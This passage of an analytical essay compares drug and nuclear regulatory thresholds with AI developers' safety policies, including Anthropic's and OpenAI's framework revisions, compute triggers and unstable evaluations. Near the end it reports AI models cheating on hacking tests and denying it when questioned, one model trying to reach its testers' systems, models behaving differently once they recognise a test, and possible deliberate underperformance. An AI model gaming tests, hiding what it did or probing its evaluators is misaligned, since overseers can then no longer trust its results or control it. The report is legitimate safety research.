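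In June 2026 the agency reversed itself again and told uniQure that the three-year analysis could serve as the primary basis for accelerated approval. It wanted to agree on a confirmatory trial before the company applied, and was willing to consider a control group receiving standard care instead of sham surgery. No new trial results had come in since the refusal. Makary, the FDA commissioner, and Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and gene therapies, had both left by then. *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (Bell, 2026) reported that some analysts saw the new leadership as more flexible. BioCentury (2026) noted that other companies working on rare diseases could now cite the case.

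In the same month, the FDA issued draft guidance listing the conditions under which an external control can support a drug. The course of the disease should be well understood, the treated and control groups and their other treatments should be very similar, and observation should start at a comparable point. The endpoint should be objective, and the effect in the planned analysis should be too large for bias to explain. uniQure has a large database and a large estimated effect, but its endpoint combines clinicians' ratings with tests, and the patients being rated and tested know they had the surgery.

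uniQure applied on 2 September. Four weeks later it published four-year results, which were not part of the application. The high-dose patients had declined 44% more slowly than the controls, but the probability of a difference that large by luck was 14.4%, so the therapy missed its primary endpoint. Reuters' *UniQure’s Huntington’s therapy fails to significantly slow disease progression, shares plunge* reported a 55% fall in the shares before trading opened.

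The new analysis used an updated version of the Enroll-HD control group. When uniQure repeated it with the older version, the slowing rose to 54% and the probability fell to 4.1%, which would have passed. The company labelled this repeat analysis post hoc, meaning devised after seeing the data. Its reasoning is sensible, because more than half of the data for the updated control group were missing at four years, and the people who dropped out had been getting worse faster than those who stayed.

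The published averages give it some support. The controls lost 1.39 points in three years but only 0.22 more in the fourth year. If they had continued at their earlier pace, the treated patients' advantage at four years would have been about 0.95 points instead of 0.71. But the treated patients' average loss also grew sharply between the third and fourth years, from 0.28 points to 0.90, though the two figures cover slightly different groups. If the control group had been randomised, nobody could have changed the result by choosing between two versions of a database.

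On 2 November uniQure announced that the FDA had accepted the application for priority review, with a decision due by 1 May 2027. The agency tentatively plans an advisory committee meeting, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*. The confirmatory trial will enrol about 200 people, two thirds of whom will get the therapy, and will measure how well participants manage everyday activities over three years.

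### Other disputes of 2026

In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine because the company had compared it with a standard-dose flu shot, when older people are advised to get a stronger one. Moderna replied that the agency had accepted this comparison before the trial began, although the agency had recommended the stronger shot for people over 65. About a week later the FDA agreed to review the vaccine, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. As with uniQure, FDA staff had told the company which design they preferred and which they would accept, and an official later treated the preference as a requirement.

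Companies working on rare diseases complained of a pattern. Disc Medicine had its drug for a rare blood disorder rejected that month, and BioSpace's *UniQure Eyes Phase 3 for Huntington’s Gene Therapy Despite Makary’s Apparent Criticism* quotes analysts at the bank Stifel on "a string of negative [FDA] decisions". A rejection does not show that the FDA broke its word, and companies and their investors have an interest in saying that it does. The FDA cannot easily answer them, since it usually keeps its dealings with a company confidential while a drug is under review. Having an unnamed official respond on a conference call does little to solve this, because outsiders cannot check the minutes that either side is describing.

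### One main trial

Also in February, Prasad and Makary announced that the FDA would by default ask for one adequate, well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or data from related drugs. The law has allowed this since 1997, and more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market on one pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive. Prasad and Makary said the FDA could still ask for two trials when a drug's mechanism is vague, when the outcome is a surrogate or short-term one, or when the trial has flaws. They also listed a contemporary control group, rather than a historical one, as a sign of a credible trial, which is consistent with the refusal uniQure received a few days later.

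They announced the policy in a medical journal, and former FDA officials criticised how the agency had developed and announced it, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. Under the draft guidance, which followed in June, a company relying on one trial will generally have to show either that the trial is "highly persuasive" or that the confirmatory evidence is "strong", according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Public comments closed on 22 September, and the guidance will not bind the agency even when final.

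These adjectives are standards in Kaplow's sense, and they replace a required number of trials, which anyone could count. Requiring two trials could be wasteful, but the second mattered for aducanumab because the doubts about the drug came largely from ENGAGE. If Biogen had run only EMERGE, it would have had a trial that met its primary endpoint and a drug that visibly removed plaque, which looks a lot like one good trial with confirmatory evidence.

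The case for flexibility is strongest for a disease like Huntington's, which has few patients and no treatment. Families may reasonably accept a risk of error that would be unacceptable for a new painkiller. If the FDA had been strictly bound by an agreed endpoint, it would also have had to approve Vascepa's wider use based on a proxy that its own advisers no longer trusted. But companies accept the cost and risk of a demanding trial partly because they expect the FDA to act on a clear result. If the decision depends on who runs the agency at the time, a company may do better to run a cheaper trial and spend more effort on lobbying. Flexibility can also harm patients, since an injection into the brain cannot be reversed.

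Congress addressed part of this problem in December 2022, when it gave the FDA explicit power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. The FDA had given Biogen until 2030 to finish its confirmatory trial of aducanumab, but Biogen stopped the trial before completing it. uniQure expects to begin screening patients for its confirmatory trial before the end of 2026, months before the FDA's decision is due.

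## What became of AI thresholds between 2023 and 2026

AI developers write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and judge the results, so there is often nobody to complain in public when they change their minds, as a drug company usually does when the FDA changes its mind about a trial. The best evidence of what AI developers did is in their policy documents and the reasons they gave for revising them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of every change to the policy since September 2023. The log makes Anthropic's departures easier to find than its competitors', but that doesn't mean there were more of them.

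### Late and incomplete tests

The 2023 policy required Anthropic to retest its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months, and to leave a sixfold safety margin. The margin has to be larger than the fourfold interval because a model could fall just short of triggering a warning, and Anthropic could then raise effective compute fourfold before testing again. If the margin really is sixfold, the larger model would still be below the dangerous level. If the margin is smaller than Anthropic thinks, a model could pass that level between two tests.

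In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy. The company had finished its latest tests three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without amending the policy, although one reading of the text required an amendment. Some of its tests had left out basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin.

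Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk and explained that staff had used the three extra days to improve their elicitation. The delay hardly matters, but the missing margin is more serious. Anthropic had committed to a numerical margin, then admitted that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

Anthropic dealt with most of these problems by changing the rules. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, because frequent testing left its teams too little time to improve their methods. It also replaced the sixfold margin, and a rule to use 1% of training compute for elicitation, with more general requirements. The review is evidence of good faith as well as failure, because outsiders would probably not have discovered any of the lapses if Anthropic had not reported them.

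Outsiders also have trouble when a company publishes its results late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. Until then, the public could not tell whether the model had passed its tests or had not been tested at all. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google had described the March release as experimental and said it stood by its commitments.

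### Rewriting the criteria

Most changes to AI thresholds were rewrites, made openly and dated. These are the main ones in Anthropic's log, excluding changes to the threshold for AI research.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a duty to show that a model is far enough below each threshold | Fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one |
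| 2.0, October 2024 | Turned the self-replication threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing, with no automatic rise in safeguards | Those abilities, at the level first chosen, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the tests for each level before developing models at the level below | Thresholds do not fall naturally into numbered levels |
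| 2.2, May 2025 | Removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | The main danger comes from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, which a few insiders hardly affect |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Ended the commitment to hold back models, whatever competitors did, until their risks were acceptable | If one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace |
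| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | The new wording better matches the threat of concern |

The 50% score on self-replication tasks, the clearest number in the first policy, therefore lasted 13 months as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic may well have been right that the level was too low. But a developer can learn this only by building models that approach the threshold, which is also when a stricter threshold becomes burdensome. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer changed a threshold because it was too low or because it was burdensome.

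Version 2.0 was stricter in one respect. Under the old approach, a model that did not reach the stated score was safe to release with existing protections. Under the new one, Anthropic had to make a positive case that the model was well below the threshold. In Kaplow's terms, Anthropic replaced a rule with a standard, but it also decided in advance how to handle doubt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to act as though a model has passed the threshold if it cannot make that case.

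Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moved further from fixed tests. The company writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed or which safeguards will be needed. It now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that developers may differ widely over what counts as a good argument.

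The description of the harm also changed. Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk with examples of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By 2026 the company used the term in its "plain meaning", gave existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and left definitions with specific thresholds to separate documents written for particular laws.

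The rewritten weapons threshold shows how hard it can be to tell whether a criterion has become stricter. In February 2026 it covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert members to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May it has covered models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists such a project would otherwise have to recruit, where the damage could be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The minimum harm is now lower, but the required ability is greater and more clearly defined. Anthropic also fixed the baseline at what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023, so competitors' newer models do not raise it.

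OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 originally scored models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI cut the levels to two, High and Critical, and the main categories to three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It dropped persuasion because it planned to address that risk through its usage policies and rules for model behavior. The High threshold for biology now has a fixed baseline. A model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021.

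Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, building on its own research into how AI systems manipulate people. Within five months, one company had removed a risk from its list of thresholds and the other had added much the same one. Choosing what to measure is a judgement, and neither company had to defend its choice to a regulator.

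Zhu found that most traceable changes weakened or removed a commitment, which fits much of this record. But counting changes ignores their size, and the end of the pause commitment matters more than several of the others.

### A waiver that replaced the rule

Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains how this clause expanded. The policy's second version, of October 2024, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself a similar option, provided it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly and judged that it did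 not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

In version 3.0, Anthropic removed the commitment itself. Its stricter measures, such as security that could stop the best-resourced governments from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund describe the old version as starting from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match them. Under the new version, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

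Anthropic argues that safety depends on what all developers do, and that a careful company that stops while others continue loses its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could mean an expensive upgrade or a pause.

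Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They thought a pause had always been unlikely, and preferred that a company admit this rather than maintain a promise it would not honour. But they pointed out that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, which could have prompted governments to act. A report in which a company rates the risk as unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model will not have the same effect.

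When the NRC uses enforcement discretion, the repair deadline stays in the licence. Anthropic instead changed the specification before it needed a waiver. It wrote in the same document that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Making the change early was honest, but it means no later event will count as a breach.

Some of the safeguard remains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) requires the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any report that justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway. Anthropic has also promised to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, or strong evidence that every relevant competitor can contain the risks. To apply either condition, Anthropic must know a great deal about companies that keep their work secret.

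### Acting when a danger could not be ruled out

The clearest case of a developer applying its threshold was Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in earlier models. When it tested Claude Opus 4, it could not establish that the model had the ability, but it could no longer clearly rule it out. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous answers.

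In this case Anthropic acted on doubt, as its policy specified, much as a hospital laboratory moves its cultures to BSL-3 once someone suspects anthrax. The commitment had also given Anthropic a reason to develop the safeguards in advance. The company regards this pressure as one of the successes of its early policies, and Karnofsky has stressed how much work the ASL-3 protections took.

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covered. In the change log, the company explained why it thought this threat did not matter at that level, but did not say whether it could have met the older standard in time.

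The safeguards were also incomplete. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed. It disclosed the gap in a risk report in August 2026 and raised its estimate of the past risk, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Contractors are presumably less likely than the general public to try to make weapons. But for eleven months, anyone who checked the policy would have concluded that Anthropic had taken the stated action, when it had taken only part of it.

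Other developers also took precautions when they were unsure how dangerous a model was. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same with GPT-5 in August. That month Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, which is set below the critical level, and it added safeguards while it investigated further. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts these precautionary releases among the main developments of 2025.

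This is a better record than one might expect from the fields with longer histories. The NRC went through a draft order, a phone call and a vote to decide what to do about a plant that was very probably leaking, and the plant kept running. The AI companies had easier decisions, though, because their safeguards were ready and they could sell the models with them in place. None of these cases tested whether a company would hold back a finished product because its safeguards were missing.

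### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic has had much more trouble with its threshold for models that automate AI development, which it added in 2024 and has rewritten several times since. If models do this work, AI could advance faster than the company can test for every other danger.

| In force from | What counted as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A model able to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. A higher threshold covered dramatic acceleration of progress |
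| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress at twice the rate expected without AI's help |
| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, and further acceleration must look likely |

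On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level researcher threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Under the policy then in force, a model counted as having crossed the threshold unless Anthropic could show that it was below it. Anthropic had faced the same kind of doubt with Opus 4 and made the opposite decision.

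The answer made little practical difference. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The same day, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered similar material. It had committed to such reports because it did not want to rely on the subjective assessments alone. Fourteen days later, version 3.0 removed the entry-level threshold and the duty to write that case.

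METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company rated the risk from automated research very low. METR agreed with the rating but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone, but other evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded it.

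The April wording refers to doubling the rate of AI progress. If more computing power and better methods normally make AI training nine times more effective each year, doubling that rate would make it 81 times more effective in a year, because two years of ninefold growth would fit into one. Anthropic chose this measure to make clear that it did not mean doubling its researchers' productivity, which would speed up progress by less.

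The July revision added a second comparison, with the earlier speed of progress. Suppose progress used to run at a speed of 10 and would now have slowed to 6 without AI's help, because the easy discoveries are gone, but runs at 12 with that help. This is twice the speed expected without AI, so it could meet the April test, but it is only 1.2 times the old speed, so it fails the July test. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress, even if AI sustains it, gives no strong reason to expect that. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

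This reasoning is sound but incomplete. The change also made the threshold harder to meet, and it took effect on 8 July, a week before the assessment date for Anthropic's next risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the revision near the start, so readers can see that the criterion and the finding changed in the same period.

Anthropic concluded in that report that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. It rated the overall risk as low, though its best tests of research tasks had become weak evidence because models were scoring near the maximum. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But METR, which had seen a private version of the report, found it plausible that the models had crossed what it calls the early warning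 threshold by 15 July.

The dispute is over a very small difference. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. So "less than a factor of 2" was true, but METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

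METR's wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, put the pace of improvement since October 2025 at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Pfizer's protocol stated how sure the statisticians had to be that efficacy was above 30%, whereas Anthropic's threshold gives no required level of certainty and relies on words like "plausible" and "likely".

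After reading the study and Anthropic's policy, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that progress had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, and had not taken part in the study or seen the unredacted version. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

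Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn. Mowshowitz reports that the company put the speed-up at no less than 1.5 in its safety documents for Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 in those for a Haiku model. He adds that data on unreleased models bring the estimate to about 1.9. In the documents for its stock market listing, the company warned on 26 October that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

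The day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected progress. The policy covers both because it applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling. Including expectations makes sense because by the time results show faster progress, the research behind it is already done. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Zinner points out that the company has published too little of the forecasting evidence for readers to judge it.

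Anthropic therefore applied this criterion earlier than the evidence strictly required, by its own reading, or several months late, by Cotra's. It is also not entirely clear what the company must do as a result. At this threshold the policy lists plans for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of AI development, systematic checks on its models' behaviour and reports open to outside review. In the April version, though, the duty to seek outside review and the promises about competitors apply when a *model* crosses the threshold, so a finding about the company's overall progress that names no model does not obviously trigger them. On 10 November Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications.

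Twenty days later, it announced a pause in general releases. The policy permitted this pause but required a delay only in the two situations involving competitors.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects this pattern to continue, with developers changing or getting round a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and acting anyway when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below it. Mowshowitz would still prefer companies to honour thresholds that seem not to matter. The 72-hour limit on nuclear repairs supports this view, since crews obey it without reconsidering it each time.

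### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a sentence

Rereading is the hardest kind of departure to detect, but one suspected case became public. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High for cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating. The company again described the rating as a precaution. Its framework links a High cybersecurity rating to several safeguards, including protection against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) when staff use the model widely inside the company.

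The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged within days that OpenAI had released the model without these misalignment safeguards. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and possibly a new Californian law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that it had complied, saying the safeguards are needed only when a model combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human help. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" on this point and said its proxy tests suggested that the model lacked such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the wording did not look ambiguous.

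OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that cannot work for long without supervision has fewer chances to cause harm by itself. OpenAI may also have meant this all along. But it offered the interpretation in the safety report for the model in question, when it already knew which reading would let the release go ahead. It also had only indirect tests of autonomy, the condition it relied on. OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument by amending the framework before the release and explaining why, as Pfizer did when it dropped the analysis at 32 cases.

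In a sense, OpenAI got into difficulty because it was cautious. If it had decided that the evidence for a High rating was too weak, nobody could have accused it of missing the safeguards that the rating requires. The usefulness of a precautionary rating depends on the actions attached to it, and a developer that expects a dispute over those actions has a reason not to give the rating.

### Counting operations

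Training compute is one AI trigger that leaves much less room for argument. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning.

A company with 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second would reach the European threshold in about 12 days and the Californian one in about 116. It can therefore work out before training starts whether a model will be covered, without eliciting the model's capabilities, choosing a baseline or deciding what counts as "meaningful" help.

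Counting the operations takes some judgment. For example, someone has to decide whether to include those that another model used to write training data, and the European Commission has issued guidelines on such questions. A developer can also argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. These uncertainties are small compared with those over whether progress has doubled.

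But the number of operations is a weak proxy for danger, mainly because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a rate Anthropic uses as an illustration, abilities that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2025 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below both thresholds.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 to train V3, released in December 2024. V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on most common tests, but only GPT-4 is over the European threshold.

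Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that improvements in AI models increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, and from letting models use more computing power while they work out an answer. Neither threshold counts the computing that a model uses to answer its users. A company can therefore sell a weaker and a stronger form of the same model, both with the same number of training operations.

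The consequences of crossing these thresholds are fairly mild, so errors are tolerable. The developer has to notify officials, assess and document the risks, or publish a safety framework, and California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year. If a harmless model crosses a threshold, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork. A law that stopped development at the same threshold would halt some harmless models and allow smaller ones that are just as dangerous.

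## Whether the thing tested and the measurement are stable enough

The number of operations used to train a model stays the same after its release, but what people can do with the model keeps changing. People who doubt that AI can have criteria like those of the older fields often start from this difference, then add that AI has no accepted measurements and that nobody knows how a test score relates to harm. All three objections have substance, but they tend to overstate how settled drugs, reactors and microbes were when regulators first wrote rules for them.

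### A product that keeps changing

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask in *An FDA for AI?* whether AI meets the conditions that let the FDA regulate drugs as it does. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. The testing and the veto support each other, because a firm tests more carefully when the results could stop a sale. A drug company also has a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, since much of its future profit will come from drugs the agency has not yet reviewed.

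| Condition | Drugs | Advanced AI, as Carpenter and Ezell saw it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to regulate | A molecule | Fine-tuning and added tools can change a model's risk, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product |
| Known firms | Companies that need approval and patents | A few known developers, but cheaper training could bring in many small ones, and other firms often run the finished models |
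| Ways to measure risk | Regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it will | Some harms have never happened, and some nobody has imagined |
| Visible testing | Hospitals, funders and the FDA all know that a trial is under way | Developers share little and document their tests unevenly |
| Visible development | Insurers and doctors make it hard to sell a secret drug | A laboratory could train a model quietly, though data centres might notice a very large training run |
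| Supporting institutions | A manageable number of firms, and doctors with professional standards | Still at an early stage |

Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles. The first is enforcing rigorous tests and limits on development. The second, perhaps more important, is that AI has no established indicators for catastrophic risk, while a drug trial has enough patients to count side effects. The second obstacle looks smaller when AI is compared with nuclear power, because regulators cannot count core melts in a trial either.

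Carpenter and Ezell add that none of this is an "impossibility result", because AI might meet the conditions later. The FDA did not start with these conditions in place. A 1906 law let the government inspect and remove drugs only after they were on sale. The FDA gained a veto over new drugs in the 1930s, and drug makers had to prove that their drugs worked only after a 1962 change. Even the molecule became a clear thing to regulate partly because the law defined categories such as the "investigational new drug".

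Nuclear plants also change after a regulator has approved them, and section 50.59 separates the changes that need the NRC's permission from those that don't. A similar rule for AI would state which changes to a model call for new tests. Anthropic's first policy had a simple version, which called for new tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute. But an engineer can usually calculate what a new pump will do, while an AI developer often has to try a new tool or a round of fine-tuning to learn its effect. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anybody can change the model without telling the developer.

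A drug company asks for approval to treat a particular disease, so the FDA can weigh the benefit to those patients against the side effects. A general-purpose model has no defined set of uses to assess in this way. Developers have dealt with part of this problem by setting a separate threshold for each kind of harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, whatever the model is sold for. The nuclear siting limit similarly applies to any reactor design. These thresholds don't weigh benefits against harms, though, and a model that helps many vaccine researchers may also help a few people who want a weapon.

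Timing is a more awkward difference between drugs and AI. A drug that fails its trials endangers hardly anyone, but an AI model can cause harm before its release if thieves copy it or the developer's own staff put it to risky use. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator should approve some training runs before they start. Nuclear regulators already require a company to get a permit before it builds a reactor, not only before it runs one.

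### Scores that depend on the tester

Two laboratories that heat the same fuel cladding in the same way should get similar results, but an AI model's score depends far more on who tests it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from this test. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed 11 steps on average, and the two best models of April 2026 completed 22.

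A model's score depends partly on the testing budget. Models got up to 59% further with a budget of 100 million tokens (fragments of words) than with 10 million, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A nuclear engineer can treat a clean break of the largest pipe as the worst pipe break, but an AI tester has no largest budget or best prompt to stop at, so somebody else might always get a higher score. Anterola and colleagues want criteria to name the budget and the testing software in advance. This would make results comparable, though an attacker would not have to keep to the same budget.

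The number of attempts also matters. AISI first reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, and later reported six of ten. With so few attempts, luck alone could explain the difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards once its rate of full takeovers is distinguishably above zero. They require the lower end of the statistical range to be above zero so that a single lucky run can't trigger the safeguards. But with the method they name, one success is enough to raise the lower end above zero. That may be acceptable, since a model that has succeeded once is evidently capable of a takeover. Missing a real capability is more worrying. A model that succeeds one time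 in ten has about a 35% chance of failing all of its first ten attempts, and the testers would then record a zero. With 50 attempts, that chance falls to about 0.5%.

Developers that agree on a measurement may still respond to it differently. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity and applied the safeguards in its framework. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the result triggered no requirements under it. Anthropic chose to restrict the model's release anyway.

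Tests also become too easy as models improve. Leading models now solve about 93% of Cybench, a set of hacking problems that several companies used, and have reached the top of the scale on a set of long written questions about biological threats. Once nearly every model gets nearly full marks, the test cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a merely good one. Under a policy that requires a developer to rule danger out, such a test still has some use, because the developer can no longer treat it as evidence that the model is safe, as happened with Claude Opus 4. But the developer then needs a harder test to find out anything more, and has to write it after seeing how able the model is.

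### Models that cheat or suspect a test

A more unusual problem is that a model can respond to the test itself. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five advanced models for cheating on a set of hacking tasks. All five cheated, meaning that they got an answer by a route the testers did not intend, and most did not admit it when questioned. AISI describes its figures as lower bounds because its detection software probably misses some cases. In one test, which a setup mistake had made impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

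When a model cheats on a test, testers overestimate its skill at the intended task if they count the shortcut as a success, but may underestimate it if they count the shortcut as a failure, because the model might have solved the task honestly had the shortcut not been there. For a threshold on hacking, the ability to get round the test is itself a worrying result.

Models also increasingly recognise tests, but this matters less if they then behave as they would have anyway. Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) gives these figures and complains that the company did not report how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

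One small experiment suggests that the change can be large. On a task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2, the version of the same model that Anthropic sells generally, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The experimenter, writing as peralice (2026), did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Awareness of tests is also rising in Chinese models, which went from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

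Most of these figures concern conduct. They do not show that any model has hidden a dangerous ability by failing a task on purpose. But Anterola and colleagues raise that possibility for one of Anthropic's biology trials, in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than the model before it. One explanation is that the model was aware of the test, and another is that the trial had few participants.

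Car regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015 American officials revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during them. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and the European Union later added road tests to its rules. An AI developer can similarly study records of how people use a model, but only once the model is in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also describes signs from pre-release tests that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so such checks may get harder.

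### A drug-style trial of uplift

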